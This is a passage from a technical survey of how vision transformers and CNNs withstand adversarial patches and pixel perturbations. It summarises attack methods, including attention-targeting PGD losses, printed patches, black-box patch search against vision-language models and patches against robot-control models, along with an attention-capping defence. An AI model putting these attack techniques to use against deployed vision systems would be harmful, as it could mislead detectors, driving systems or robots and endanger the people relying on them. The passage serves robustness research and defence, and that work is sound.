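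Chowdhury, Pratamasunu and Fukui (2026), in *Do We Still Need Rotation-Invariant Architectures?*, tested whether training can change how architectures rank under corruption. They trained ten networks on ten ModelNet40 classes, first normally and then with an extra loss term that rewards similar features for a clean cloud and for rotated, noisy or partly hidden versions of it. They measured accuracy across 15 types of corruption.

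After ordinary training, PointNet averaged 66.3%, DGCNN 80.6% and Point Transformer 77.8%. With the extra term, they averaged 76.6%, 78.8% and 77.2%. The change in training narrowed the gap between PointNet and DGCNN from 14.3 percentage points to 2.2 without changing any of the architectures.

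## Small patches against image classifiers

When a patch lines up with a vision transformer's grid, it alters only one input token, so its effect can reach the classification token only through attention. Patches therefore test the argument more directly than attacks that shift every point in a point cloud. Three research groups ran such tests on ImageNet in 2021 and 2022. All three found that a single small patch usually fooled transformers more often than CNNs, but the gap depended on the patch's position, how the models were trained and the number of pixels changed.

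### An attack on the attention scores

The gradient through the values is typically about 20 times as large as the gradient through the attention weights, so PGD rarely optimizes the patch to draw more attention. The imbalance is smaller in the last layers. In the twelfth layer of the base ViT (ViT-B), the gradient through the values is about four times as large.

To correct for this, Lovisotto and colleagues added a term to the attack's loss that rewards high pre-softmax scores between the patch's key and the other tokens' queries. A variant counts only the classification token's query.

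Large query and key matrices are one of the three conditions that help a single key capture most queries. In trained models, the early layers meet this condition best. The largest singular value of the two matrices' product falls from 61 in ViT-B's first layer to 5 in its sixth, and from 175 to 29 over the same layers of DeiT-B. DeiT-B was more robust than ViT-B despite its larger singular values, so large values make capture possible but don't predict which model will resist a patch better.

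### One patch on ImageNet

Lovisotto and colleagues placed a 16×16-pixel patch in the top left corner of 1,000 ImageNet images and optimised it separately for each image. The table shows robust accuracy under four attacks. Random search uses no gradients, and with momentum, each PGD step also uses earlier gradients. The last column adds the attention term for the classification token.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Random search | PGD | PGD with momentum | With attention term |
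|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 80.6% | 70.8% | 55.1% | 49.0% | – |
| ViT-B | 85.0% | 49.8% | 13.5% | 3.1% | 0.1% |
| ViT-B, 384-pixel images | 86.4% | 65.9% | 31.2% | 13.2% | 1.9% |
| DeiT-B | 82.0% | 57.3% | 36.0% | 16.8% | 13.1% |
| DeiT-B, 384-pixel images | 82.0% | 71.2% | 58.8% | 41.7% | 40.6% |

ViT-B and DeiT-B are less robust than ResNet-50 even when the attack omits the attention term, which is designed for transformers and has no equivalent for ResNet-50. PGD with momentum, which works the same way on both architectures, reduces accuracy to 3.1% for ViT-B and 16.8% for DeiT-B, compared with 49.0% for ResNet-50. Adding the attention term makes a substantial difference only for ViT-B on larger images.

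The patch's position matters more. A patch in the centre of the image reduced ResNet-50's accuracy to 31.1%, while ViT-B and DeiT-B stayed close to their earlier results, at 0.2% and 11.7%. This fits the earlier finding that a CNN's features depend mostly on the middle of their receptive fields. ResNet-50's accuracy was about 18 percentage points higher with the patch in the corner, a difference equal to roughly half of its lead over DeiT-B there.

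The patch's position changes how DeiT-B on 384-pixel images ranks against ResNet-50. With the patch in the centre, the strongest attack left DeiT-B with 42.3% accuracy, higher than ResNet-50's. The comparison slightly favours DeiT-B, because the same patch covers 0.17% of its image and 0.5% of ResNet-50's smaller one.

Training also matters. ViT-B and DeiT-B have the same architecture and size, so the 13-point difference between them on 224-pixel images must come from how they were trained. ResNet-50 differs from both in training and architecture, and is much smaller.

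The transformers were much less vulnerable when the patch covered only part of a token. Robust accuracy was 6.3% for ViT-B and 39.2% for DeiT-B with a patch of 12 by 12 pixels. It rose to 50.1% and 65.3% with a patch of 8 by 8 pixels, a quarter of the token's area.

Lovisotto and colleagues also tried to force one particular wrong class. PGD with momentum succeeded on 38.9% of images for ResNet-50, 42.7% for ViT-B and 75.2% for DeiT-B. On 384-pixel images, the rates were lower, at 23.8% for ViT-B and 4.7% for DeiT-B. The attention term barely changed any of these results. They tested a single target class, which may have been unusually easy or hard for some of the models.

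### Object detection

The same attack was very effective against DETR, a model that finds and labels objects in a scene. DETR uses a CNN to turn the image into a grid of features, which become the tokens of a transformer. Lovisotto and colleagues placed a 64 by 64 pixel patch, less than 0.64% of the image, near the top left corner and tried to make DETR miss objects anywhere in the scene.

They measured performance on 100 photographs by mean average precision, a score out of 100 that combines how many objects a model finds with how accurately it locates them. They ignored boxes that lay mostly under the patch, so the scores reflect the patch's effect on the rest of the scene. The attention term targeted one of at least 625 tokens in the transformer's first layer.

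| CNN inside DETR | No patch | Ordinary patch | Patch with attention term | Same patch, one token restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 53.0 | 34.9 | 21.0 | 51.9 |
| ResNet-50, finer grid | 54.3 | 17.7 | 7.3 | 52.9 |
| ResNet-101 | 54.4 | 31.8 | 2.1 | 48.9 |
| ResNet-101, finer grid | 56.7 | 34.7 | 4.2 | 56.6 |

The last column comes from a follow-up test in which Lovisotto and colleagues replaced only the targeted token with its counterpart from the unpatched image. This restored most or nearly all of the lost performance.

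The CNN also has a wide receptive field, so the patch could have altered features near distant objects before the transformer processed them. But restoring one token removed the errors, which wouldn't have happened if the CNN had caused them this way. The damage must have spread from that token through attention. This is the clearest evidence that global attention can carry a local change across an image and cause errors far away.

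Restoring the same token changed the scores by only about four points at most against ordinary patches. Those patches caused their damage through other tokens. The experiment also didn't include a CNN detector, so it doesn't show whether DETR is more fragile than a detector without attention.

### Matched training and random damage

Gu, Tresp and Qin (2021), in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?*, made a fairer comparison by training ResNet-50 with the same recipe and ImageNet data as DeiT-S. ResNet-50 has 25 million parameters and a clean accuracy of 78.8%, compared with 22 million and 79.9% for DeiT-S.

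They then damaged some of the 196 squares in each image, either with ordinary corruption such as noise and blur or with an optimised patch. They counted how often this made a model misclassify images that both models had classified correctly before, so lower figures are better:

| Damage | Squares | ResNet-50 | DeiT-S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary corruption | 32 | 3.7% | 1.8% |
| Ordinary corruption | 96 | 18.2% | 7.4% |
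| Ordinary corruption | 196 | 49.8% | 38.9% |
| Optimised patch | 1 | 30.6% | 61.5% |
| Optimised patch | 2 | 59.3% | 95.4% |
| Optimised patch | 4 | 87.2% | 100% |

DeiT-S copes better with ordinary corruption than its ResNet counterpart but is about twice as easy to fool with one optimised patch. A smaller pair, DeiT-T and ResNet-18, showed the same reversal. Different training data cannot explain the result. An attack tailored to attention cannot explain it either, because the attack maximised the ordinary classification loss and had no attention term.

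Patch position can't explain it either. Gu and colleagues mapped the fooling rate across the image and found that DeiT was about equally vulnerable everywhere, while ResNet was most vulnerable in the centre. ResNet's pattern persisted in photographs whose main object was in a corner, which suggests that the architecture causes it rather than the location of the objects.

They attribute both DeiT's resistance to corrupted patches and its vulnerability to adversarial ones to attention. In their visualisations, DeiT gave corrupted patches little weight, but adversarial patches drew attention away from the object. Gradients showed a similar pattern. An adversarial patch covering 0.5% of the image accounted for 2.0% of the total gradient in DeiT-S, but only 0.4% in ResNet-50. Random damage rarely produces a key that matches many queries, whereas an attacker can search for one.

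Lovisotto and colleagues may have stopped their attack too soon, which could explain some of ResNet-50's apparent robustness and affect the size of the gap. They ran only 250 steps, although their steps were larger at first. Gu and colleagues ran up to 10,000, and their successful attacks needed an average of 455 steps on ResNet-50 and 294 on DeiT-S.

### Fixed weights, local windows and smoother attention

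Gu and colleagues also tested MLP-Mixer, which cuts images into squares as a ViT does and combines information from all of them in every block. The weights for combining them stay fixed after training, so an attacker can't change how much one square contributes to another. One patch fooled the base version on 31.4% of images, about the same rate as for ResNet-50 and about half the rate for DeiT-S.

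This result is evidence against the claim that a global receptive field causes fragility, because MLP-Mixer has one from its first block yet resisted patches about as well as a CNN. It suggests instead that the fragility comes from weights that depend on the input. However, this comparison is less well controlled than the one between DeiT-S and ResNet-50, because the base MLP-Mixer is considerably larger than DeiT-S.

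Swin, which restricts attention to windows, was about as robust as the CNNs. Gu and colleagues suggest that a single patch can't dominate Swin's attention because the patch interacts only with nearby tokens, and with different groups of them in different layers. LeViT, which combines convolution with attention, fell between the CNNs and the vision transformers in robustness.

They then made DeiT's attention more even by dividing every score by a temperature T greater than 1 before softmax. Suppose a patch's token scores 5 higher than each of 196 others, which gives it 43% of the attention. With T = 2, the lead shrinks to 2.5 and the share to 6%. This made the transformers more robust to patches with little loss of clean accuracy, but had little effect on Swin. The receptive field stayed global, so the gain came from how the model distributed its attention. An attacker can still regain the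 43% share if the patch can raise the original lead to 10.

Alignment with the grid also affects how well a patch works. When Gu and colleagues placed patches at random positions, which usually spread them over several tokens, the fooling rate for DeiT-S fell from 61.5% to 47.9%, still higher than the rate for ResNet-50.

Shifting a finished patch by one pixel without optimising it again reduced its fooling rate on DeiT-S to 0.3%. Shifting it by 16 pixels, so that it again covered exactly one square, gave 8.4%. For DeiT-T, the corresponding rates were about 2.5% and 29%. An attacker who can't control the alignment therefore has to optimise the patch for many possible positions.

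### How the number of altered pixels changes the ranking

*Patch-Fool* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) found that the same transformer can be more or less robust than a CNN depending on what share of the pixels in a square of the image the attacker changes. The attack chooses the square that contributes most to other tokens in the fifth attention layer, then optimises its pixels to cause an error and draw more attention to the square. For ResNets, which have no attention weights, it chooses the square with the largest average gradient.

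This choice of position affects the comparison. *Patch-Fool* reports that when the attack uses only the classification loss, one patch reduces robust accuracy to 6.3% for DeiT-S and 24.0% for ResNet-50. For the larger DeiT-B and ResNet-152, the figures were almost equal, at 22.1% and 22.6%. With random positions, ResNet-152 would have led by seven points. With two patches, the gap widened again, to 1.3% for DeiT-B and 7.4% for ResNet-152.

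A sparse version of the attack limits the total number of pixels that may change. Fu and colleagues gave this limit as a share of the image, and the following table converts it to approximate pixel counts. A full square has 256 pixels.

| Altered pixels | Squares they may occupy | DeiT-S | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1 | 69.0% | 57.0% |
| 50 | 1 | 59.7% | 49.0% |
| 150 | 1 | 26.8% | 30.7% |
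| 200 | 1 | 16.6% | 26.5% |
| 250 | 1 | 7.9% | 24.0% |
| 250 | 4 | 3.6% | 6.9% |
| 250 | 16 | 1.4% | 1.2% |
| 250 | All | 3.6% | 0.2% |

DeiT-S is more robust than the CNN when the attacker changes only a few pixels in one square, but less robust when most of the square's pixels change. If the attacker can spread 250 changes over the whole image, the CNN is again less robust. Concentrating the changes in one square gives the attacker more control over that token's key and value, while scattered changes alter many tokens slightly.

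The last two rows show that the attack sometimes missed changes that would have fooled the model. DeiT-S scored higher when the attacker could change pixels anywhere than when the attacker was confined to 16 squares, even though the first attacker can do everything the second can. The broad pattern is probably sound, but small differences between the models may come from how well the attack searched.

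Limiting the size of each change has a similar effect. When Fu and colleagues let the attacker change one square by at most 8/255 per pixel, robust accuracy was 66.8% for DeiT-S and 51.2% for ResNet-50. The two were nearly equal at 64/255, and at 128/255 DeiT-S had 14.5% and ResNet-50 had 24.6%.

Gu and colleagues got the opposite result at 8/255. Their patches fooled DeiT-S on 4.1% of images and ResNet-50 on 2.9%, and the gap was wider for the smaller pair of models. One likely reason is that Gu and colleagues trained the ResNets with DeiT's recipe, whereas Fu and colleagues used the official pretrained models. The two groups also chose patch positions differently.

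Training choices can have effects this large. On CIFAR-10, Gu and colleagues trained versions of ResNet-18 that had receptive fields of the same width and differed only in how they normalised their features. One version had a patch fooling rate of 51.3% and another 71.1%, with clean accuracies of 93.6% and 93.8%.

Of the three groups, only Fu and colleagues compared adversarially trained models in these experiments. They used a fast form of training that allows a change of up to 4/255 to every pixel:

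| Model | Training | Clean accuracy | One patch | Two patches | Four patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-T | Ordinary | 72.0% | 4.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| DeiT-T | Adversarial | 66.4% | 22.5% | 6.3% | 0.7% |
| ResNet-18 | Ordinary | 71.8% | 12.7% | 2.6% | 0.1% |
| ResNet-18 | Adversarial | 60.1% | 23.5% | 11.6% | 2.7% |

Adversarial training without patches reduced the CNN's lead under one patch from 8.7 percentage points to 1.0, but increased its lead under two patches from 2.5 points to 5.3. These models are small, and training against patches might change the ranking again. Still, the large gaps between ordinarily trained models don't reliably predict the gaps after adversarial training.

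### Why early tests favoured transformers

Mondal and Jagtap point out that some early reports of robust vision transformers compared them with CNNs that were smaller or had less training data. Weak attacks are another likely reason transformers looked robust. Under the corner patch, the same DeiT-B model's robust accuracy fell from 57.3% with random search to 36.0% with PGD, and then to 16.8% when Lovisotto and colleagues added momentum. With random search alone, the 384-pixel version would have looked slightly more robust than ResNet-50.

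Even an attack that targets attention can be weak if its loss gradients are small. Fu and colleagues rewarded high attention weights after softmax, but these weights barely respond to small changes in score when the patch's token receives little attention. When Lovisotto and colleagues tried this loss using PGD with momentum, ViT-B kept 17.5% robust accuracy, compared with 3.1% without any attention term.

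Their own term also needed careful scaling. Without a step that brings queries and keys to a common average length, ViT-B kept about 80% accuracy under attack, close to its clean accuracy, which could have been mistaken for almost complete immunity to patches.

Patches made for other models can also make a transformer look more robust than it is. In *The Unseen Adversaries*, Kumar and Agarwal (2026) tested ten classifiers with patches optimised on three CNNs. ViT-B's accuracy fell only from 85.1% to 82.7%, while ResNet-50's fell from 82.7% to 60.9%. Kumar and Agarwal take this as a sign that global attention makes models more robust. But Swin, which uses local attention, had a similarly small drop, from 85.7% to 83.7%. Since patches optimised directly on ViT-B can reduce its accuracy almost to zero, its small drop here mainly shows that patches made for CNNs transfer poorly to transformers.

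Weak attacks don't explain every report that favours transformers, though. Many early studies tested small changes to the whole image, and successful patch attacks don't contradict their results. Fu and colleagues found DeiT-S more robust than ResNet-50 under AutoAttack with very small changes, but less robust to their patches.

### Printed patches

A printed patch has to work without exact alignment, and under different lighting and camera angles. Shao (2023), in *Random Position Adversarial Patch for Vision Transformers*, trained a small network to generate patches that force a chosen class wherever they appear in an image. They succeeded this often in digital tests:

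| Patch width | Share of image | ViT-B | ViT-L | Swin-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 pixels | 4.6% | 6.7% | 2.7% | 59.5% |
| 64 pixels | 8.2% | 69.6% | 64.3% | 96.8% |
| 80 pixels | 12.8% | 97.1% | 88.7% | 99.6% |

Making one patch work on many images and at any position is evidently much harder than optimising it for a single image. A patch of the first kind, nine times the area of a token, rarely succeeded against ViT-B, whereas Lovisotto and colleagues optimised a patch for each image and needed only one token's area to cause some error on nearly every image.

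Swin was the easiest model to fool here, the reverse of what Gu and colleagues found. One possible reason is the size of the patches. Swin's first attention windows are 28 pixels wide, so a 64-pixel-wide patch always covers at least one of them completely, and confining attention to windows then offers less protection. The models' training also differed, and the comparison included no CNN.

Shao also printed patches on A4 paper and photographed them beside objects with a phone, indoors and outdoors. Some still fooled ViT-B when the paper was bent or the camera was at an angle. Shao gives example photographs but no success rate, so the test shows that printed patches can work but not how reliably.

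Cools, Maathuis and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers*, simulated creased clothing with patches designed to hide a person from a classifier. They tested four vision transformers with the same basic design but different pre-training. The patches hid the person in 40.0% of images for a ViT pre-trained on a large version of ImageNet, and in 66.4% for one pre-trained on the standard version. The rates were 99.97% for DINO, an encoder trained without labels, and 65.2% for the newer DINOv3.

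Pre-training therefore seems to matter a lot even when the architecture stays almost the same. But these patches covered 30–60% of the image and could have worked just by hiding the person. Cools and colleagues didn't test plain patches of the same size, which would have separated the effect of the adversarial pattern from the effect of covering the person. The DINOv3 result is also hard to interpret because they give the model's clean accuracy as 81.0% in one place and 94.2% in another.

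### Vision-language models and robots

Many systems that answer questions about images use a vision transformer to encode the image and a language model to write the answer. An attacker may need access only to the encoder. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) used gradients from the image encoder alone to mislead several open models, in one case making a model describe a tank as an ambulance. The attack made small changes to the image instead of adding a patch.

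Patches can also mislead vision-language models. *Revealing Physical-World Semantic Vulnerabilities* (2026) used infrared images of people to test a patch designed for physical use. With the patch, CLIP's image encoder labelled one person "zebra" with 91.8% confidence. In LLaVA-1.6, which combines a CLIP encoder with a language model, the patch lowered the score for image descriptions from 68.0 to 52.8. Three earlier kinds of pattern lowered it only to between 61.1 and 63.9.

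An attacker can also construct patches without access to the model's internals. In *Attacking Hard-Label Large Vision-Language Models with Model-Sensitive Adversarial Patch Designs*, Ai, Chen and colleagues (2026) first black out each part of an image in turn and measure how much the model's written answer changes. They then replace the most sensitive part with noise and adjust it at random, using the adjustments that move the answer further from the original to choose the next change. If this fails, they try the next most sensitive part. The method needs no attention weights or gradients, so it would work equally well on a model without attention.

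When a model controls a robot, errors can accumulate over a task. *Detect and Suppress* (Horiba, Aoki and colleagues, 2026) tested two robot-control models in simulation with a patch that appeared ten times during each attempt. The success rate fell from 54.4% to 26.0% for π0.5 and from 41.4% to 6.2% for SmolVLA. With three appearances, the rates were 46.8% and 18.6%, respectively.

These experiments show that patches remain a problem for recent systems built on vision transformers. They can't show how much of the problem comes from global attention, because none of them includes an otherwise similar system with a convolutional encoder.

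## Patches that change distant predictions in image segmentation

A semantic segmentation model labels every pixel of an image, for example as road, car or sky, so researchers can put an adversarial patch in one corner and check which labels change elsewhere. This test isn't possible with a classifier, which gives one label for the whole image. If global attention spreads local damage, it should make labels far from the patch easier to change.

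### A comparison of eight models

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues ran this test in *Towards Robust Semantic Segmentation against Patch-based Attack via Attention Refinement*. They used ADE20K, a set of photographs labelled with 150 classes, and put a patch of 150 by 150 pixels in the lower right corner, which would cover 8.6% of a 512 by 512 image. They optimised each patch for its image over 400 steps.

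The attacker aimed either for a class swap, which replaces each class in the image with one that doesn't appear in it, so all the road might become carpet, or for a label map made up of stripes of random classes. The score is the overlap between the model's output and the attacker's target as a share of their combined area, averaged over the classes. A higher score means a more successful attack, and 100% would mean that every pixel got the label the attacker wanted.

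| Attention | Model | Class swap | Stripes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | ConvNeXt, UPerNet head | 5.9% | 4.7% |
| None | ResNet-101, FCN head | 7.0% | 7.1% |
| None | PoolFormer, FPN head | 9.6% | 9.5% |
| Local | Swin, UPerNet head | 20.8% | 16.5% |
| Local | Swin, SeMask head | 29.3% | 26.1% |
| Global | ResNet-50 with an attention block | 40.4% | 38.7% |
| Global | ViT, Segmenter head | 74.6% | 64.2% |
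| Global | DeiT, UPerNet head | 79.2% | 85.1% |

The head turns the features into labels. Small differences in this table mean little, because the published baselines for the same model sometimes disagree, though by much less than the table's large gaps. For example, ViT's class-swap score is 70.4% elsewhere in the results. One small difference is in the stripes scores, where ResNet-50 with attention scores 28.7%, barely above the higher of the two Swin scores.

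A low score also doesn't prove that the labels stayed correct, since they could be wrong in a way the attacker didn't choose. For four models with attention, Yuan and colleagues measured the share of pixels outside the patch that were labeled correctly. It was 80–83% on clean images. Under the class swap, it fell to 9.1% for ResNet-50 with attention and 7.6% for SegFormer, another transformer with global attention, but only to 34.5% and 41.6% for the two Swin models. They don't report this share for the models without attention.

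Distance from the patch hardly protected SegFormer. Its class-swap score was 52.4% with the patch in the centre and 46.6–49.3% with it in a corner.

The gap between local and global attention was smaller when the attacker was trying to cause any kind of error. On Cityscapes, a set of street photographs, a 100-by-100-pixel patch reduced the overlap between predicted and correct labels from 76–79% to about 25% for two models with global attention and about 37% for the two Swin models.

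### What the controls isolate

Three of the eight models share the UPerNet head. The one with ConvNeXt, a CNN designed along the same lines as Swin, scored 5.9%, the one with Swin scored 20.8%, and the one with DeiT scored 79.2%. So the head can't explain the order, although changing it moved Swin's score by more than eight points.

PoolFormer keeps the layout of a transformer but replaces attention with averaging over small neighbourhoods. It scored 9.6%, close to the CNNs, so the transformer layout alone doesn't make a model vulnerable. ResNet-50, a CNN, scored 40.4% with a block that applies global attention to its features, whereas the deeper ResNet-101 without attention scored 7.0%. Together, these results suggest that the vulnerability comes from attention rather than the rest of the transformer.

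These results don't show which property of attention is responsible. PoolFormer's averaging is local and its weights are fixed, so replacing attention with it removes both the wide receptive field and the input-dependent weights. The backbones, their training and most of the heads also differ, so no pair of models in the table differs only in attention.

The effective receptive field fits the ranking better than the theoretical one. Yuan and colleagues found that the effective receptive field was small for ConvNeXt, moderate for Swin and nearly the whole image for ViT. The theoretical receptive field can't account for the ranking, because ResNet-101's is 1,027 pixels wide, enough to reach from one corner of a 512-pixel image to the opposite one, yet the attacker had little control over its labels.

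### Wide context without attention

Networks can also gather distant context without attention. Nakka and Salzmann (2019), in *Indirect Local Attacks for Context-aware Semantic Segmentation Networks*, compared several ways of doing so on Cityscapes images of 1,024 by 512 pixels. The attacker could alter only background, such as road and buildings, at least a given distance from any vehicle or person. The goal was to make the vehicles and people take the label of the nearest background and so disappear. The table gives the share of their pixels that did:

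| Network | How it gathers context | 50 pixels away | 100 pixels | 150 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCN | Ordinary convolution | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| DRN | Filters that sample pixels further apart | 22% | 3% | 1% |
| DANet | Attention | 81% | 43% | 10% |
| PSPNet | Averages over regions of several sizes | 73% | 60% | 23% |
| PSANet | Attention | 71% | 65% | 47% |
| U-Net | Shrinks the image, then enlarges it | 70% | 60% | 47% |

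FCN, PSPNet and PSANet all use ResNet-50 as their backbone, and the FCN was trained together with PSANet, so this is a closer comparison than most. Adding a module that gathers context from a wide area made it much easier to change the labels of pixels far from the patch.

But networks without attention were also vulnerable. At 100 pixels, PSPNet and U-Net were more vulnerable than DANet, which uses attention. U-Net may have been an easy target, because Nakka and Salzmann trained it themselves and it reached an overlap of only 34% on clean images, compared with 64–73% for the others. PSPNet, however, had the highest overlap on clean images. These results support the argument that wide receptive fields increase vulnerability, but they are evidence against attention being the only cause.

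The attacker in this test could alter all the background beyond the minimum distance, an area much larger than a patch. Nakka and Salzmann also trained a single pattern to work on every image when placed in the centre, changing pixel values by up to about 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the pattern covered 1% of the image, it changed 37% of PSANet's labels but only 2–4% for FCN, DRN, PSPNet and DANet. At 9% of the image, it changed 90% of labels for PSANet, 83% for PSPNet, 42% for DANet, 28% for DRN and 18% for FCN, including the labels under the pattern itself.

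PSPNet's results fit the earlier point about averaging. Its pooling gives each position a fixed weight, so a pattern's influence grows with its size. PSANet can give a small pattern more weight. DANet should be able to do so too, but at 1% it was nearly as resistant as FCN, so global attention allows a small pattern to have a large influence but doesn't guarantee it.

*IPatch* (Mirsky, 2021) confirmed that patches can control distant labels in CNNs. The patches were 80 pixels wide, covered less than 4% of a street photograph, and were meant to make the model assign a chosen label to a small central region. All 32 combinations of encoder and architecture were vulnerable for at least one class. Patches designed for a single image usually worked at distances of up to about 62% of the way from the centre to the corner.

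Mirsky thinks such patches work by imitating context. For example, buildings on one side of a street make buildings on the other side more likely. This would explain why a patch can't make a model predict distant objects in a blank image.

However, Mirsky's ranking of architectures differs from Nakka and Salzmann's. PSPNet was the least vulnerable of the four Mirsky compared. Mirsky left out a fifth architecture, which does have global attention, because it didn't work with the attack software, so the comparison can't show whether attention would have made the models more vulnerable.

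### Later tests on street scenes

Three fast models built for driving behaved more like FCN. In *On the Real-World Adversarial Robustness of Real-Time Semantic Segmentation Models*, Rossolini, Nesti and colleagues (2022) found that the damage often stayed near the patch but could still be severe. A patch covering 8.6% of a Cityscapes image reduced the overlap with the correct labels outside the patch to 43% for ICNet, 22% for BiSeNet and 53% for DDRNet, compared with 65–76% for a patch of random noise.

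Splitting the same area into two patches, one in each half of the image, reduced it further, to 21%, 20% and 35%. We would expect this if each patch mainly damages the area around it.

Two more recent experiments compared SegFormer with CNNs and got different results. Shekhar, Devkota and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Model Transferability of Adversarial Patches in Real-time Segmentation for Autonomous Driving*, optimised a separate patch for each of seven models and placed it in the centre of the image, covering 1.9% of the area. SegFormer's overlap with the correct labels was 81% with random noise and 45% with the optimised patch. Five of the six CNNs lost 13 percentage points or less, but BiSeNetV2 fell slightly further than SegFormer, from 68% to 30%.

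In Shekhar and colleagues' example images, the damage stayed near the patch in the CNNs but reached distant parts of the scene in SegFormer. This matches the result on ADE20K, but they show only four images and didn't measure how the damage varied with distance from the patch.

*OmniPatch* (Aggarwal, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) trained one patch of the same size to work on both kinds of model. It reduced the scores of three PIDNet CNNs by 15–17% of their clean values, those of two BiSeNets by 10–13%, and SegFormer's by 9%. SegFormer lost the least even though the first half of the training targeted it alone. The comparison isn't quite fair, because Aggarwal and colleagues had to shrink the images for SegFormer to save computing power. A patch trained only against a transformer might also do more damage to it than one that must fool CNNs too.

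### Capping the attention weights

If a patch does its damage by capturing attention, limiting the weight of any one token should help. Yuan and colleagues replace each attention score a with

a′ = ½ · (a/(1 + |a|) + 1) · ln((N − 1) · T/(1 − T))

before softmax, where N is the number of tokens and T is the largest weight allowed. However large a becomes, a/(1 + |a|) stays between −1 and 1, so a′ stays between 0 and the logarithm. In the worst case, one token has the highest possible score and the other N − 1 tokens have a score of 0. Softmax then gives that token a weight of

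[(N − 1) · T/(1 − T)] / [(N − 1) · T/(1 − T) + (N − 1)] = T.

They chose T = 0.3. With 1,024 tokens, the new scores range from 0 to 6.1, and the gap between two tokens that originally scored 5 and 0 shrinks to 2.5. The temperature that Gu and colleagues used in classifiers can shrink the gap just as much, but the cap is harder to overcome, because raising the higher original score from 5 to 10 widens the new gap only from 2.5 to 2.8.

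The defence also sets each attention weight to zero with probability one half, in both training and use, so that the model sometimes ignores the patch. Random dropping adds little. On SegFormer, the class-swap score fell from 49.3% to 46.8% with dropping alone, to 34.1% with the cap alone and to 33.7% with both.

The full defence lowered the class-swap score for every model:

| Model | Attention | No defence | Temperature | Cap and dropping |
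|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 with attention | Global | 40.4% | 32.0% | 14.6% |
| SegFormer | Global | 49.3% | – | 33.7% |
| ViT | Global | 70.4% | 57.0% | 53.8% |
| DeiT | Global | 79.2% | 75.1% | 51.7% |
| Swin, UPerNet head | Local | 22.8% | 18.0% | 14.3% |
| Swin, SeMask head | Local | 30.6% | 22.5% | 18.3% |

Scores on clean images fell by less than one point, while the temperature lowered ViT's score by almost five. The cap doesn't change the theoretical receptive field, so these gains are good evidence that the size of the attention weights matters.

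Most of the accuracy loss remained, though. Under the class swap, the share of pixels outside the patch that were classified correctly rose from 9.1% to 25.6% for ResNet-50 with attention and from 7.6% to 13.9% for SegFormer, compared with 80% or more on clean images.

One likely reason is that the cap applies to each token separately, and a large patch covers many tokens. If a 512-by-512-pixel image is cut into squares of 16 by 16 pixels, a 150-by-150-pixel patch in the corner completely covers 81 of the 1,024 squares. If those 81 tokens all had the highest possible score and the rest had the lowest, the patch would receive 97% of the attention without any token exceeding its limit. An attacker may not achieve this in practice.

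Adversarial training gave about the same protection without changing the attention mechanism. When the attacker was trying to cause any error on Cityscapes, rather than a specific one, the attention defence raised SegFormer's overlap with the correct labels from 23.6% to 32.7%, and adversarial training designed for segmentation raised it to 32.9%. The two methods were also within about one point of each other on each of three other models. Combining them helped a little more. The adversarial training took roughly three times as long.

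### Attackers who know about the cap

Yuan and colleagues tested two attacks designed with the defence in mind, one that rewards uneven attention weights and one that rewards attention to the patch. Both scored lower than the standard attack on the class swap, so they were probably too weak to settle how well the defence works. Against the defended SegFormer, they scored 30.8% and 31.2%, compared with 33.7% for the standard attack. Against the defended DeiT, they scored 37.1% and 39.1%, compared with 51.7%.

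An attacker who knows more should do at least as well as one who knows less, because they can leave out the extra term. A version of AutoAttack adapted to segmentation did better than either, with 39.1% on SegFormer and 60.4% on DeiT, although it was not designed for this defence.

The cap may have weakened the two attacks by shrinking their gradients. Both attacks reward attention weights after softmax, so their gradients pass through the cap, a/(1 + |a|), whose slope is 1/(1 + |a|)². At a score of 10, the slope is less than 1% of its maximum. An adapted version of the attack by Lovisotto and colleagues avoids this problem by rewarding the uncapped scores, and it reached 34.1% and 57.0%.

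Testing the random dropping properly requires an attack that averages its gradients over many random draws. The closest attack in the tests averages over transformations of the image, such as rotation and added noise, and it scored 31.3% and 49.4%. The defence still beat the undefended model under all ten attacks, so it probably helps. It is unclear how much of the benefit would remain against a well-designed attack.

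### Why classification can point the other way

Mao and colleagues found that classifiers with Swin's local attention are less robust than those with global attention when the attacker may change every pixel. Yuan and colleagues attribute the contradiction to differences in both the attack and the task. A classifier needs only enough evidence for one answer, so if an attack corrupts the most informative region, global attention can use evidence from others. A segmentation model has to label every pixel, and a patch leaves most of the image intact, so global attention mainly lets the patch affect predictions elsewhere in the image.

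This explanation is plausible, but an attack on every pixel disturbs the other regions too, so they don't provide clean evidence. The explanation also relies on a comparison in which both the task and the attack differ. Tests of patches on classifiers change only the attack, and most of them also found models with global attention more vulnerable. Those results are hard to reconcile with Yuan and colleagues' suggestion that a local patch may matter little in classification.

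When Nakka and Salzmann let the attacker change every pixel of the image given to the segmentation models, 90% of FCN's labels were wrong, compared with 83% for PSPNet, 92% for PSANet and 82% for DANet. The attack needed larger changes for FCN, up to 0.10 per pixel instead of 0.05–0.06, so FCN was still somewhat harder to attack. But it was no longer nearly immune, as it had been to distant changes. This suggests that the kind of attack matters more than the task.

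## Small changes to every pixel, before and after adversarial training

An attack that changes every pixel slightly doesn't need attention to spread its effects across the image, though attention could still amplify the changes or average them out. Early comparisons of vision transformers and CNNs under such attacks reached opposite conclusions, largely because they used different attack strengths and differently trained models. Later studies that matched or tuned the training found no consistent disadvantage for global attention.

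### Normally trained models in 2021

Mahmood and colleagues found ViTs as vulnerable as CNNs. On ImageNet, they let the attacker change each pixel by up to 0.062, about 16/255, or four times the usual limit. They tested three ViTs, two ordinary ResNets and two Big Transfer models, which are ResNets pre-trained on a larger dataset. Under the single-step FGSM attack, robust accuracy was 23–30% for the ViTs, 12–18% for the ordinary ResNets and 29–61% for the Big Transfer models, so the most robust model was a CNN. PGD, which takes multiple steps, reduced the robust accuracy of all seven models to zero.

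Shao, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers*, reached the opposite conclusion using much smaller changes. They ran AutoAttack on publicly available models with 1,000 ImageNet images:

| Model | Clean accuracy | ε = 0.001 | ε = 0.003 | ε = 0.01 |
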